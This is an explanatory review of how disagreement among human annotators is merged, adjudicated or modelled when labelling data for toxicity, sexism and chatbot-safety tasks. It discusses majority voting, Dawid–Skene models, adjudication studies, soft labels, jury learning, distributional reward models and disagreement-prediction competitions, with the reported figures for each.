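A small group's view seldom prevails in a majority vote because few of its members rate any one comment. Suppose that a tenth of the annotators belong to the group and that five annotators, chosen at random, rate each comment. About 59% of comments will have no rater from the group, and fewer than 1% will have a majority from it. Hiring more annotators from the same pool wouldn't help, because the group would still make up about a tenth of them.

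Fleisig and colleagues built a system to estimate how the group targeted by a comment would rate it. One language model predicts whom the comment targets. Another predicts how offensive a particular annotator would find it on a scale from 0 to 4, using the text, the annotator's demographic information and their answers to a survey about online experiences. The researchers trained the second model on Kumar's toxicity ratings.

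The baseline model ignored who the annotators were. When it predicted the average rating from members of the targeted group, its typical error was 0.76 points. The full system's error was 0.59, or 22% lower. For individual ratings from all annotators, the error fell from 0.88 to 0.69.

The results show that information about annotators can improve such predictions, but not how often the targeted group disagrees with the majority. The improvement may also come partly from recognising individual annotators, and the same doubt applies to Zhang and Çöltekin's result. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of survey and demographic answers belonged to more than one person, so most sets identified a single person. However, adding an ID number for each annotator made the predictions worse. The researchers suggest that their language model makes poor use of such codes.

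The system also has to identify the target correctly. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled themselves, it named exactly the right groups for 58% and at least partly the right ones for 81%. They warn against using its predictions instead of recruiting members of the group, or assuming that all members think alike. They recommend using it to find comments that need more labels from a particular community or a decision by a human moderator.

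How much weight to give the targeted group's view depends on the project. A researcher who wants to know whom a comment hurts should ask the people it targets. A platform with a written rule against slurs needs to know whether the comment contains one. Members of the group may be better at recognising a coded slur, but the platform doesn't have to adopt their view of which slurs to ban.

### The case for merging

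Merging also has advantages, because annotators make mistakes and keeping every label preserves them. The DICES raters who judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's reply were answering the wrong question, so it would be odd to treat their labels as a minority view. If each annotator mislabels 5% of items at random, a majority of three will be wrong on only about 0.7%. Averaging has a similar advantage for scores, and in the word-pair test, averaged ratings were far more repeatable than single ones.

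Better merging can also improve the models trained on the labels. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared merging methods on a task with one right answer, the price category of a product. The researchers simulated the votes of 12 annotators and trained classifiers on the merged labels. One type of classifier scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher out of 100 with Dawid–Skene labels than with majority labels. For a simpler classifier, the choice of merging method changed the score by less than one point. Simulated annotators may fit the assumptions of the Dawid–Skene model better than real ones, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

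A policy owner may also need one answer, because a platform has to remove a post or leave it up even if its moderators are divided. The platform can publish or train on the merged label and still keep the originals, so that it can merge them again later by another method.

### When one hidden truth is a reasonable assumption

The latent-truth model suits questions whose answer doesn't depend on who is asked, such as a product's price category or whether a chatbot gave a crisis number. It can also suit a policy judgement if the guidelines settle the matter, as Röttger's full guidelines seem to have done for most tweets, though merging then changes few labels. The model also requires annotators to be right more often than not and their mistakes to be largely independent.

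Merging removes only some kinds of error, even when an item has one correct label. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate errors that come from the item, from the annotator's lasting tendencies, and from the circumstances of the moment. Their examples involve checking claims. Someone may correctly mark "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true and later mark it false by mistake. More labels will cancel such slips. Someone without medical knowledge may always reject a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, and more labels will help only if most of the other annotators know better. If an ambiguous claim misleads nearly everyone in the same way, the merged label will be wrong too.

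The assumption fails if annotators are giving their own views. It also fails if the guidelines leave two defensible readings, as with "endorse", because there is then no correct label to estimate until the company chooses one, however many labels it collects. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study in which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain it.

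Anthropologists have a similar method for cases where the truth is what a group believes. In cultural consensus theory, as *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) describes it, researchers estimate the group's shared answers and score each person's competence by how closely that person's answers match them. They can then fairly treat low agreement as a lack of cultural knowledge, provided the sample contains only one culture. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) uses a version of the theory that allows several consensus answers, for samples that contain more than one culture.

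Chew and colleagues offer a statistical method for judging whether a labelling task behaves as if it has one shared truth or a different truth for each annotator. The Dawid–Skene error rates can also help a company tell careless annotators from those applying a different rule. A careless annotator will usually miss unsafe items and flag safe ones. B and C catch 90% of the unsafe items, and nearly all their supposed errors are safe items flagged as unsafe, which suggests that they are applying a stricter rule. They could also be judging the user's message by mistake instead of the reply, which would produce one-sided errors too. To find out, someone at the company would have to read the replies they flagged, most of which are deflections.

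## How does adjudication settle disagreements?

An adjudicator reads items, usually only those on which annotators disagreed, and decides their final labels. Majority votes and latent-truth models use only the annotators' labels, but an adjudicator can also consult the item itself and the guidelines.

### Four procedures

The simplest procedure is to have a senior person decide. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes a careful version, in which two annotators used medical records to answer questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. When the answers differed, a senior haematologist opened the same records, saw both answers with the evidence for each, and could adopt either or give a third. If only one annotator had answered, the haematologist checked that answer too.

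A panel can instead discuss the item until its members agree. For *Abusive Language Detection in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021), the annotators met weekly to discuss their disagreements, consulted sources such as Urban Dictionary, and drew on their different cultural backgrounds. Some teams also name a tie-breaker. In the early stages of *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, two annotators discussed each disagreement, and if they still differed, a senior researcher made the decision.

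Annotators can also read one another's reasons and vote again, without having to agree. The Delphi method, an old forecasting technique, works this way. Anonymous experts give estimates and reasons, a facilitator summarises them, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds.

Finally, the managers can return the case to the guideline writers, who amend the rule. In the case of A and B, a senior annotator would settle the label of one reply, and a panel would probably find that the two disagreed about the word "endorse". With an amended rule, annotators would also know how to label the next deflection.

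### The SemEval sexism dataset

In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) describe how they labelled 20,000 posts from Reddit and the social network Gab for a competition between sexism-detection systems. They trained 19 annotators, all women, and used prescriptive annotation. Each post went to three annotators, who judged whether it was sexist and, if so, chose one of four categories and one of 11 finer types, such as backhanded compliments. Four experts, two of the paper's authors and two of the most experienced annotators, decided disputed posts.

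The experts decided whether a post was sexist whenever the annotators disagreed. For the category and type of sexism, two matching votes were enough. Requiring unanimity creates a lot of work for the experts. When three annotators choose between two labels, every split leaves two of the three pairs in disagreement, so if pairs disagree on 20% of posts, 30% of posts go to the experts.

Kirk and colleagues do not give the actual share, but they published every annotator's labels, so anyone can count the splits. *Explaining Matters* (2025) found "full disagreement" on more than 40% of the test posts in several of the 11 types. This presumably means that no two annotators chose the same type, in which case the experts decided. The annotators were never unanimous on threats of harm, though the test set has only 16 such posts.

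The researchers later checked some of the final labels. The ten best systems had all disagreed with the labels on the same 162 of the 4,000 test posts, and two of the researchers, apparently the two who had served as experts, read 100 of these. They concluded that 24 had the wrong label, and that nine of the 24 could go either way depending on missing context or a slightly different reading of the guidelines. At that rate, about 39 of the 162 labels would be wrong, or about 1% of the test set. The total could be higher, because the systems had learned from labels made in the same way and might repeat the annotators' mistakes.

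### The Contextual Abuse Dataset

Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing CAD*, settled all disagreements between annotators by discussion. Two annotators with four weeks of training labelled each of 26,550 Reddit entries while reading the conversation in order. They chose among six main categories, and their overall kappa was 0.583. Agreement was lowest (0.267) for counter speech, meaning replies that challenge someone else's abuse.

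The annotators discussed every disagreement with an expert, who referred to the codebook. The expert then reviewed all the labels in one go, because the codebook and the annotators' understanding of it had changed along the way. Discussion and repeated reading caught some misreadings. For example, one entry seems to insult Bernie Sanders, but the rest of the text shows that the writer is being ironic.

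This was a lot of work. If the annotators called entries neutral about as often as the final labels do, their kappa of 0.579 for that category implies that they disagreed on whether an entry was neutral for about 12% of entries, or roughly 3,200. Discussing each of these for five minutes would take about 270 hours, and disagreements about the kind of abuse would add to this.

### How many labels change?

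Several projects report how many items they adjudicated or what the adjudicators did. *Beyond the Keyword* (2026) classified Arabic posts that mention anxiety. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers recorded what AI agents did in 32 attempts at software tasks. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), two annotators labelled 98 outputs to test an automatic classifier.

| Project | Sent to adjudication | Outcome |
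|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Keyword* | 489 of 1,000 posts (48.9%) | First annotator's label 33.5%, second annotator's 50.1%, another label 16.4% |
| *CUA-SWE* | 110 answers on which the reviewers differed | Main reviewer's answer changed in 17 cases (15%) |
| *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* | 15 of 98 outputs (15%) | Classifier's score fell to 0.900 |
| *SafeTutors*, final stage | 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%) | Senior researcher chose the label |

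The shares of disputed items are not comparable, because each project set its own rule for what counted as a dispute. *SafeTutors* used three workers per item in its final stage and called on the senior researcher only when all three gave different labels. Under the rule that Kirk and colleagues used for sexism, many more items would have counted as disputes.

Adjudicators who look only at disputed items can miss many labels they would change. The reviewers for *Beyond the Keyword* also checked the 511 posts on which the annotators had agreed, and they changed 120 of those labels (23.5%). The final label differs from the first annotator's on 445 of the 1,000 posts. These differences may not all be the first annotator's mistakes, because one author proposed each final label and another checked it, and the checker may have accepted proposals that they wouldn't have made themselves. The reviewers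 also recorded no reasons for their decisions on the disputed posts, so nobody can tell how often they corrected a slip and how often they read the codebook differently.

The choice of which items to review can also favour one side. In the classifier test, the adjudicator at first reviewed only the outputs where the human label contradicted the classifier. Such a review can only raise the classifier's score, which was 0.950 afterwards. The score was 0.975 against the second annotator's labels alone. A third person, who saw nobody's labels, then reviewed every disagreement among the two annotators and the classifier, and the score fell to 0.900.

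### What discussion can resolve

Discussion works well when there is a right answer and somebody in the group can explain it. In *Cicero* (2018), crowd workers argued in pairs or small groups over several turns about a word-association task, and individual accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. The workers had also received training in how to argue.

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied when discussion fails to settle disagreements. They recruited 316 crowd workers for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, without a definition of sarcasm. In the other, they used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place.

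The researchers put the workers into groups of three, with one dissenter on each disputed text. Members explained their choices in a text chat under pseudonyms and discussed the text again an hour later. Each then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label. The analysis covers 308 groups, including 102 that had lost a member, leaving one person on each side.

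The table gives the factors that significantly changed the odds of a resolution, converted from the published model.

| Comparison | Odds of resolving the case |
|---|---|
| Everyone, and not nobody, called the case subjective | 0.12 times as high |
| Everyone, and not nobody, blamed a fuzzy definition | 0.23 times |
| Everyone, and not nobody, blamed contradictory evidence | 0.23 times |
| The quietest member wrote as much as the most talkative, and not almost nothing | 0.23 times |
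| Two against one, and not one against one | 0.51 times |

The figures for subjectivity, definitions and evidence fit the idea that discussion can't resolve some disagreements. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, and a group that has just failed to agree is likely to call the case subjective. Before the discussion, workers also predicted whether others would disagree with them. Their predictions were 61% accurate for the sentences about places, where guessing would give 50%, and not clearly better than guessing for sarcasm. It's therefore hard to know in advance which disputes are worth discussing.

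The result for how much people wrote is harder to interpret. Talkative members may have worn the others down, or the easy cases may have needed only one good explanation. Several workers said that others had pointed out something they had overlooked, which supports the second reading in some cases. The payment may also have encouraged people to give in. Workers could earn an extra 50 cents for each case in which the whole group chose the expert's answer, so a lone dissenter could cost the others money.

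*Judgment Sieve*, a workflow by Chen and Amy Zhang, is meant to avoid pointless discussions by choosing a remedy for each item. If individual annotators are unsure, the researchers add context, such as the comment a post replies to. If annotators are sure but disagree, a new group labels the item again, discusses it and writes a guideline that others can use.

Adding context to every item raised disagreement by 2.06% for word similarity and 3.54% for toxic comments, perhaps because people who know more can become surer of opposite answers. In a simulation, choosing a remedy for each of the most uncertain items lowered both average ambiguity and average disagreement, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant when Chen and Zhang included the items that needed no remedy. Choosing remedies individually seems worthwhile for the hardest items, and most of a dataset may need neither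 remedy.

### Would another adjudicator decide the same?

Few projects adjudicate the same item twice. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, did so for some chatbot answers to medical questions. Annotators had marked factual errors in each section of an answer, and the language model GPT-5 had also looked for errors. The researchers sent 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed, to medical experts and to fact-checkers, who compared the text with published sources. Two adjudicators of the same kind reviewed some of the sections.

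| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Sections with two adjudicators | 114 | 203 |
| Both found an error | 79% | 58% |
| Neither found an error | 2% | 9% |
| They disagreed | 19% | 33% |
| Alpha | 0.05 | About 0.15, calculated from the counts |

The alphas are low partly because the adjudicators found errors in most sections. Still, a second medical expert would have reversed about one decision in five, and a second fact-checker one in three. Across all 834 sections, experts and fact-checkers agreed 73% of the time. In 12% of their judgements, the experts indicated that they needed more research before deciding.

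These sections were difficult, so adjudicators might agree more often on ordinary disputes. Cecil and Freedman also can't separate slips from differences of judgement.

The choice of adjudicator affects any benchmark built on the labels. GPT-5 found 71% of the errors when experts settled the disagreements in the reference set and 80% when fact-checkers did. When the researchers instead kept only the sections on which all the annotators agreed, 2% of the errors GPT-5 flagged were real, compared with 90% after either kind of adjudication. But the adjudicators read GPT-5's comments before their final decision, and Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a confident comment may have persuaded some of them.

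### What a settled label means

A final label doesn't show why annotators who disagreed with it stopped objecting. In the Contextual Abuse Dataset, an expert led the discussions and later reviewed every label, so an annotator who expected the expert's view to win had little reason to keep arguing. Fatigue could also make annotators stop objecting in the 200th hour of discussion.

Agreement can also make people more confident than the evidence warrants. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research in which requiring juries to be unanimous led to more conflict, more changes of mind and more confidence in the verdict. They also cite work showing that people exchange fewer arguments under a time limit.

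Some research teams try to change annotators' views. *Divided by discipline?* (2024), a review of research on online misogyny, describes a team that held several rounds of discussion and "sensitization" on gender issues. As with the psychiatrists' training, this is useful when researchers want annotators to apply one definition, but it spoils a study of how readers differ.

Adjudication, like a majority vote, often discards the original split between annotators. For *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of gaps in research proposals, a senior annotator's decisions replaced the earlier labels wherever annotators had disagreed. Vidgen and colleagues kept a single rationale for each entry, even though both annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels.

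A company with a written policy has a good reply to this. It wrote the rule and is responsible for the chatbot, so it needs somebody to decide what "endorse" means, not to discover what people think. The senior annotator's label is then a ruling, and it can be legitimate even if another panel would have ruled differently.

The reply is convincing for A and B's deflection, but it doesn't cover every decision adjudicators make. A company can't settle by policy whether a medicine has a side effect, and if it asked annotators for their own views, it has no policy to apply. Even a legitimate ruling should be repeatable, because if the label depends on which senior annotator is working that day, the company is applying several policies instead of one.

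Recording the reasons for each decision should help later adjudicators, who can then follow it or explain why a new case differs. *Judgment Sieve* offers some support, since the guidelines that came out of its discussions reduced disagreement on the most disputed items, though less for toxic comments than for word similarity. The myeloma researchers sorted their disagreements into five types, which at least shows where a rule needs work.

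Suppose the company rules that changing the subject after a dangerous health claim is unsafe because the user leaves without hearing an objection. It then has to correct the old labels. If one annotator in four reads "endorse" as B does and three people label each reply, all three will mark about 42% of the deflections as safe. An adjudicator who sees only disputed items would miss those replies, so somebody has to search for them among the items everyone agreed on.

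## Can models be trained and tested on the disagreement itself?

A company that wants to know how people see replies like the deflection, without issuing a ruling, can keep every label and train a model to predict how annotators differ. Some of these models predict individual annotators' labels much better than a model trained on merged labels does. The gain in predicting the majority's label is smaller. Somebody still has to decide what to do about a text that divides people.

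### Training on the distribution of labels

The simplest change is to replace the single label with the share of annotators who chose each one, which researchers call a soft label. If A marks the deflection safe and B and C mark it unsafe, the soft label is 33% safe and 67% unsafe. In training, a classifier gives each label a probability and receives a penalty:

penalty = −Σ *p*(*j*) × log *q*(*j*)

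Here *p*(*j*) is the share of annotators who chose label *j*, and *q*(*j*) is the classifier's probability for that label. The penalty is lowest when the two match, so this item pushes the classifier towards 67% unsafe, whereas training on the majority label would push it towards 100%. Fleisig and colleagues cite work in which capturing disagreement made models more accurate and their confidence more realistic.

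But a soft label from three people is a poor estimate of how a population would label an item. If 40% of people would call a reply unsafe, three randomly chosen annotators will all mark it safe about 22% of the time, and a majority will mark it unsafe about 35% of the time. These errors partly cancel out over many similar training items, but they remain in a test that scores each item separately.

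The split also depends on the format of the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that most pairs that strongly divided annotators in one format didn't do so in the other. A model trained on either set of splits would therefore learn something about the format as well as the replies.

### A separate output for each annotator

A soft label doesn't record who chose which label. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) kept that information by predicting each annotator's label separately. They also wanted to avoid majority labels that depend on who happened to label each post.

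Their main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which a pool of 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not, with about three annotators per post. They compared an ordinary classifier, trained on majority labels, with three designs that predict all 18 annotators' labels and then take the majority. In the table, precision is the share of flagged posts that most annotators had called hateful, recall is the share of such hateful posts that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two.

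| Design | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels only | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| 18 separate models | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| One model with 18 outputs | 66.0 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 22.8 minutes |
| One model with a small final layer for each annotator | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

The last design did best because all the posts train its shared layers, while each final layer learns from one person's labels. But its F1 is only about two points higher than the ordinary classifier's, and it missed 40% of the hateful posts, compared with 31% for the ordinary classifier. A platform that mainly wants to catch hate speech might prefer the ordinary classifier. Comparing the two at the same recall would be fairer.

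On a second dataset, of emotions in Reddit posts, the design with separate final layers beat the ordinary classifier on two of six emotions. Many of the 82 annotators had supplied few labels, so the researchers repeated the test with the 53 who had supplied more than 1,000. The design then did better on four emotions, but by less than one point each, which is smaller than the variation between training runs.

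The separate outputs also give an estimate of disagreement. If the model predicts that nine of the 18 annotators would call a post hateful, the post is probably divisive. These estimates matched real disagreement better than standard measures of a classifier's confidence did, and the researchers suggest using them to choose posts for human review. But a simpler model they trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well, so a company that only wants to find divisive posts doesn't need to model individual annotators.

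*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how well they agree and trains one model per group. It reports better results than either majority labels or one model per annotator, with less training. The reduction in training is smaller when compared with the shared-layer design, which took only two minutes longer to train than the ordinary classifier. A control with random groups, like the one Orlikowski's team used, would show how much of the gain comes from pooling more labels.

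### Juries of simulated annotators

Once a model can predict individuals, a developer can choose whose predictions count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built such a system from Kumar's toxicity ratings. It works like a film recommender, combining the text with the annotator's identity and the groups the annotator belongs to. The procedure is as follows:

1. The developer describes who should fill each of 12 seats, for example "a Black woman" or "a conservative".
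2. The system picks matching annotators at random from the dataset and predicts how each would rate a new comment, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).
3. It averages the 12 predicted ratings.
4. It repeats this with 100 juries and takes the median of their averages as the verdict. It also shows how many juries would have decided differently.

A comment counts as toxic if the verdict is 1 or more, even if most jurors rate it 0. For example, if nine jurors rate it 0 and three rate it 4, the average is 1.

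The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. Suppose one group's predicted rating is 0.8 and another's is 1.4. A jury with ten members of the first group and two of the second averages 0.9, which means not toxic. Reversing the verdict would require replacing three members of the first group with members of the second, which would raise the average above 1.

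The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier, which makes the same prediction for every annotator. A version given only each annotator's demographic groups was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from modelling individuals, which fits the earlier evidence that demographics predict labels poorly. The ordinary classifier also had a much larger error for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). Jury learning nearly closed that gap, with errors of 0.65 and 0.62.

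The researchers recruited 18 volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit to choose juries, and analysed the choices of 16. The share of non-White members on these juries was 2.9 times that in the original annotator pool, and their verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments. But the jury system is also a different and more accurate model, so some of those verdicts might have differed regardless of who was on the jury. Running the same system with a jury that matched the makeup of the original annotator pool would show how many.

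### Reward models that predict a spread of scores

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) traces some failures of single-score reward models to hidden context, meaning information that affects annotators' choices but isn't given to the model. For example, one annotator may put helpfulness first and another safety, while the data include only which reply each preferred. The paper proposes predicting a range of scores for each reply.

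Suppose that a reply's scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that an annotator prefers reply 1 to reply 2 is then

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Take a blunt reply with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and a cautious reply with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 60% of annotators would prefer the blunt one, and a developer who looked only at the mean would train the chatbot to produce it. A developer who wanted to avoid replies that some people strongly dislike could subtract one standard deviation from each mean. The blunt reply would then score 1 and the cautious one 2.

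A wide spread can come from annotators changing their own minds as well as from disagreement between them, so the cautious rule might reject a reply merely because it was hard to judge. *Distributional Preference Learning* leaves open when the estimated spread is accurate. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, models that predicted a range were only modestly better than chance at recognising pairs that divided annotators.

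### Scoring a classifier against individuals

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed testing a classifier against each annotator's stable view instead of a merged label. The stable view is the label that person would give most often if asked many times. This separates real differences between people from slips and changes of mind.

The method starts with how often annotators contradict themselves. If a person departs from their stable view with probability *p*, two of their answers to the same yes-or-no question will differ with probability *r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

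*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

On Jigsaw, a set of 1.8 million online comments, annotators had labelled some comments twice. Where 55% to 60% of annotators had called a comment toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *p* is about 0.176. The method then corrects the observed split. For a comment with six toxic labels out of ten, the estimated share of people whose stable view is "toxic" is

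(0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) ≈ 0.65

The researchers drew ten new labels per comment from the corrected split and scored the classifier against each of them.

They first scored an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label, which would get a perfect score on an ordinary test. The score for toxic comments is ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other scores are the percentage of matching labels.

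| Task | Against raw individual labels | Against estimated stable views |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in photographs | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The researchers also tested a real toxicity classifier, based on a design popular in a public competition. When it was scored against stable views instead of merged labels, its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726 and its recall from 0.827 to 0.499. The paper's better-known summary, a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, compares the best published score with the imaginary classifier's. The real classifier dates from 2021 or earlier, so its score is weak evidence about current models. The imaginary classifier's scores depend on how divided the annotators were, so better models won't change them.

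Gordon, Zhou and colleagues call these the highest scores that any classifier could reach. That is true for the percentages but not for ROC AUC, because a classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could score higher than one that only answers yes or no.

The correction is also approximate. For datasets without repeated labels, the researchers estimate people's inconsistency from patterns across annotators, which raises the 0.734 to 0.806. They checked the main method on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, treating each person's most common answer as their stable view. Scores based on one raw label per person differed from scores based on these stable views, and the method closed 35.5% of that gap for ROC AUC and 27.4% for accuracy.

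### GPT-4 and the DICES raters

If models can predict annotators, a developer might skip the training and ask a general-purpose language model for its judgement. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, tested this on the 350 DICES conversations by comparing five models' safety ratings with the share of 112 raters who had called each conversation unsafe. All five models are now out of date, so the results are of historical interest.

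GPT-4 did best when it had to analyse the conversation before rating it. Its safe-or-unsafe ratings then had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' average, compared with 0.51 for the median rater and 0.72 for the average of three random raters. GPT-4 therefore matched the raters' average better than most individuals did, but not as well as a small group. Without the analysis step, GPT-4's correlation fell to 0.47, while Llama 3.1's rose from 0.53 to 0.58.

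The researchers read the conversations in which GPT-4 disagreed with most raters. GPT-4 was more lenient in 27 cases, 17 of which involved a bland reply to a request for advice on subjects such as medicine or relationships. It was stricter in 21 cases, usually because the chatbot had stereotyped a group or responded neutrally to a hateful remark. GPT-4's ratings of neutral responses resembled annotator B's.

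GPT-4 did not match any of ten ethnic and gender groups significantly better or worse than it matched random groups of the same size. But a random group the size of the Latina group could score from 0.44 to 0.64, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

Movva and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which of two ethnic groups had found a conversation more unsafe. Its answers were almost unrelated to the real gaps, but this is weak evidence that the model misunderstood the groups. With about 25 raters in each group, chance alone typically shifts the gap by some 14 percentage points, and no model can predict that shift.

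### The Learning With Disagreements competitions

Since 2021, researchers have run three public competitions, called Learning With Disagreements, for models that predict how annotators differ. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes the second, which used only subjective tasks, such as detecting hate speech and misogyny. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, which had four datasets and submissions from 15 teams. This third contest had two parts: predicting the distribution of labels for each text and predicting each annotator's own label.

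The table shows errors in predicting individual labels. For irony and inference (whether one sentence follows from another), the error is roughly the share of wrong labels. For sarcasm and paraphrase, which used numerical scales, it is the average distance between the predicted and true ratings, as a share of the scale.

| Dataset | Annotators | Best system | Always guessing the commonest label |
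|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, in nine languages | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The systems did very well on the two datasets in which the same four people had labelled everything and explained their answers. The leading systems used those explanations, which can reveal the labels, so their scores may overstate how well they would do without the explanations. On irony, where hundreds of people had each labelled some of the texts, the best system was wrong 29% of the time, compared with 32% for a fixed guess.

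On irony, the best system's estimate of the share of annotators who found a reply ironic was off by about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the fixed guess. Most texts had only about five annotators. Even a model that correctly predicted that 40% of people find a reply ironic would miss the share in a random group of five by about 17 points on average, so the best system's error may come largely from having so few annotators.

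The overall winner was a language model that received examples of each annotator's earlier labels. Its developers found that these examples greatly improved its predictions and that demographic information added almost nothing. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity did help its smaller model.

None of the four datasets concerns safety. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest doesn't show how well the systems would predict the labels of new annotators, which Leonardelli and colleagues consider likely to be critical in practice.

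### What the methods cost

A company needs about 100 annotators for each divisive reply to estimate, within ten percentage points, the share of people who would call it unsafe. A model can make this estimate with fewer annotators by learning from similar items, but it then needs many labels from each person. The Gab annotators each supplied about 4,800 labels.

These methods also need personal information. A jury can include LGBTQ+ members only if the dataset records which annotators are LGBTQ+, and somebody could match such records with other data to identify them. This is a real risk in Kumar's data, where most combinations of background answers belong to just one person. In the jury paper, Gordon and colleagues suggest warning annotators of this risk and using differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. It usually works by adding noise during training,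 which could also obscure the rare views that a jury is meant to represent.

A simulated jury is a set of predictions about how real people would rate a comment they have not read. A platform could advertise a jury of six women and six men when the system had only predicted the opinions of people who once rated 20 other comments each. Those people can't object to a wrong prediction or change their minds after hearing an argument. The jury paper warns that platforms might use simulated juries to avoid blame, and recommends that they publish each jury's make-up and check the models with the people concerned.

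Even an accurate prediction of how people will disagree doesn't determine what a platform should do. If 65% of people think a comment is toxic and 35% don't, the platform goes against the views of one group whether it removes the comment or leaves it up. It can send such comments to human moderators, but pairs of annotators in Kumar's data disagreed about 36% of the time on whether a comment was toxic at all, so the queue could be very long.
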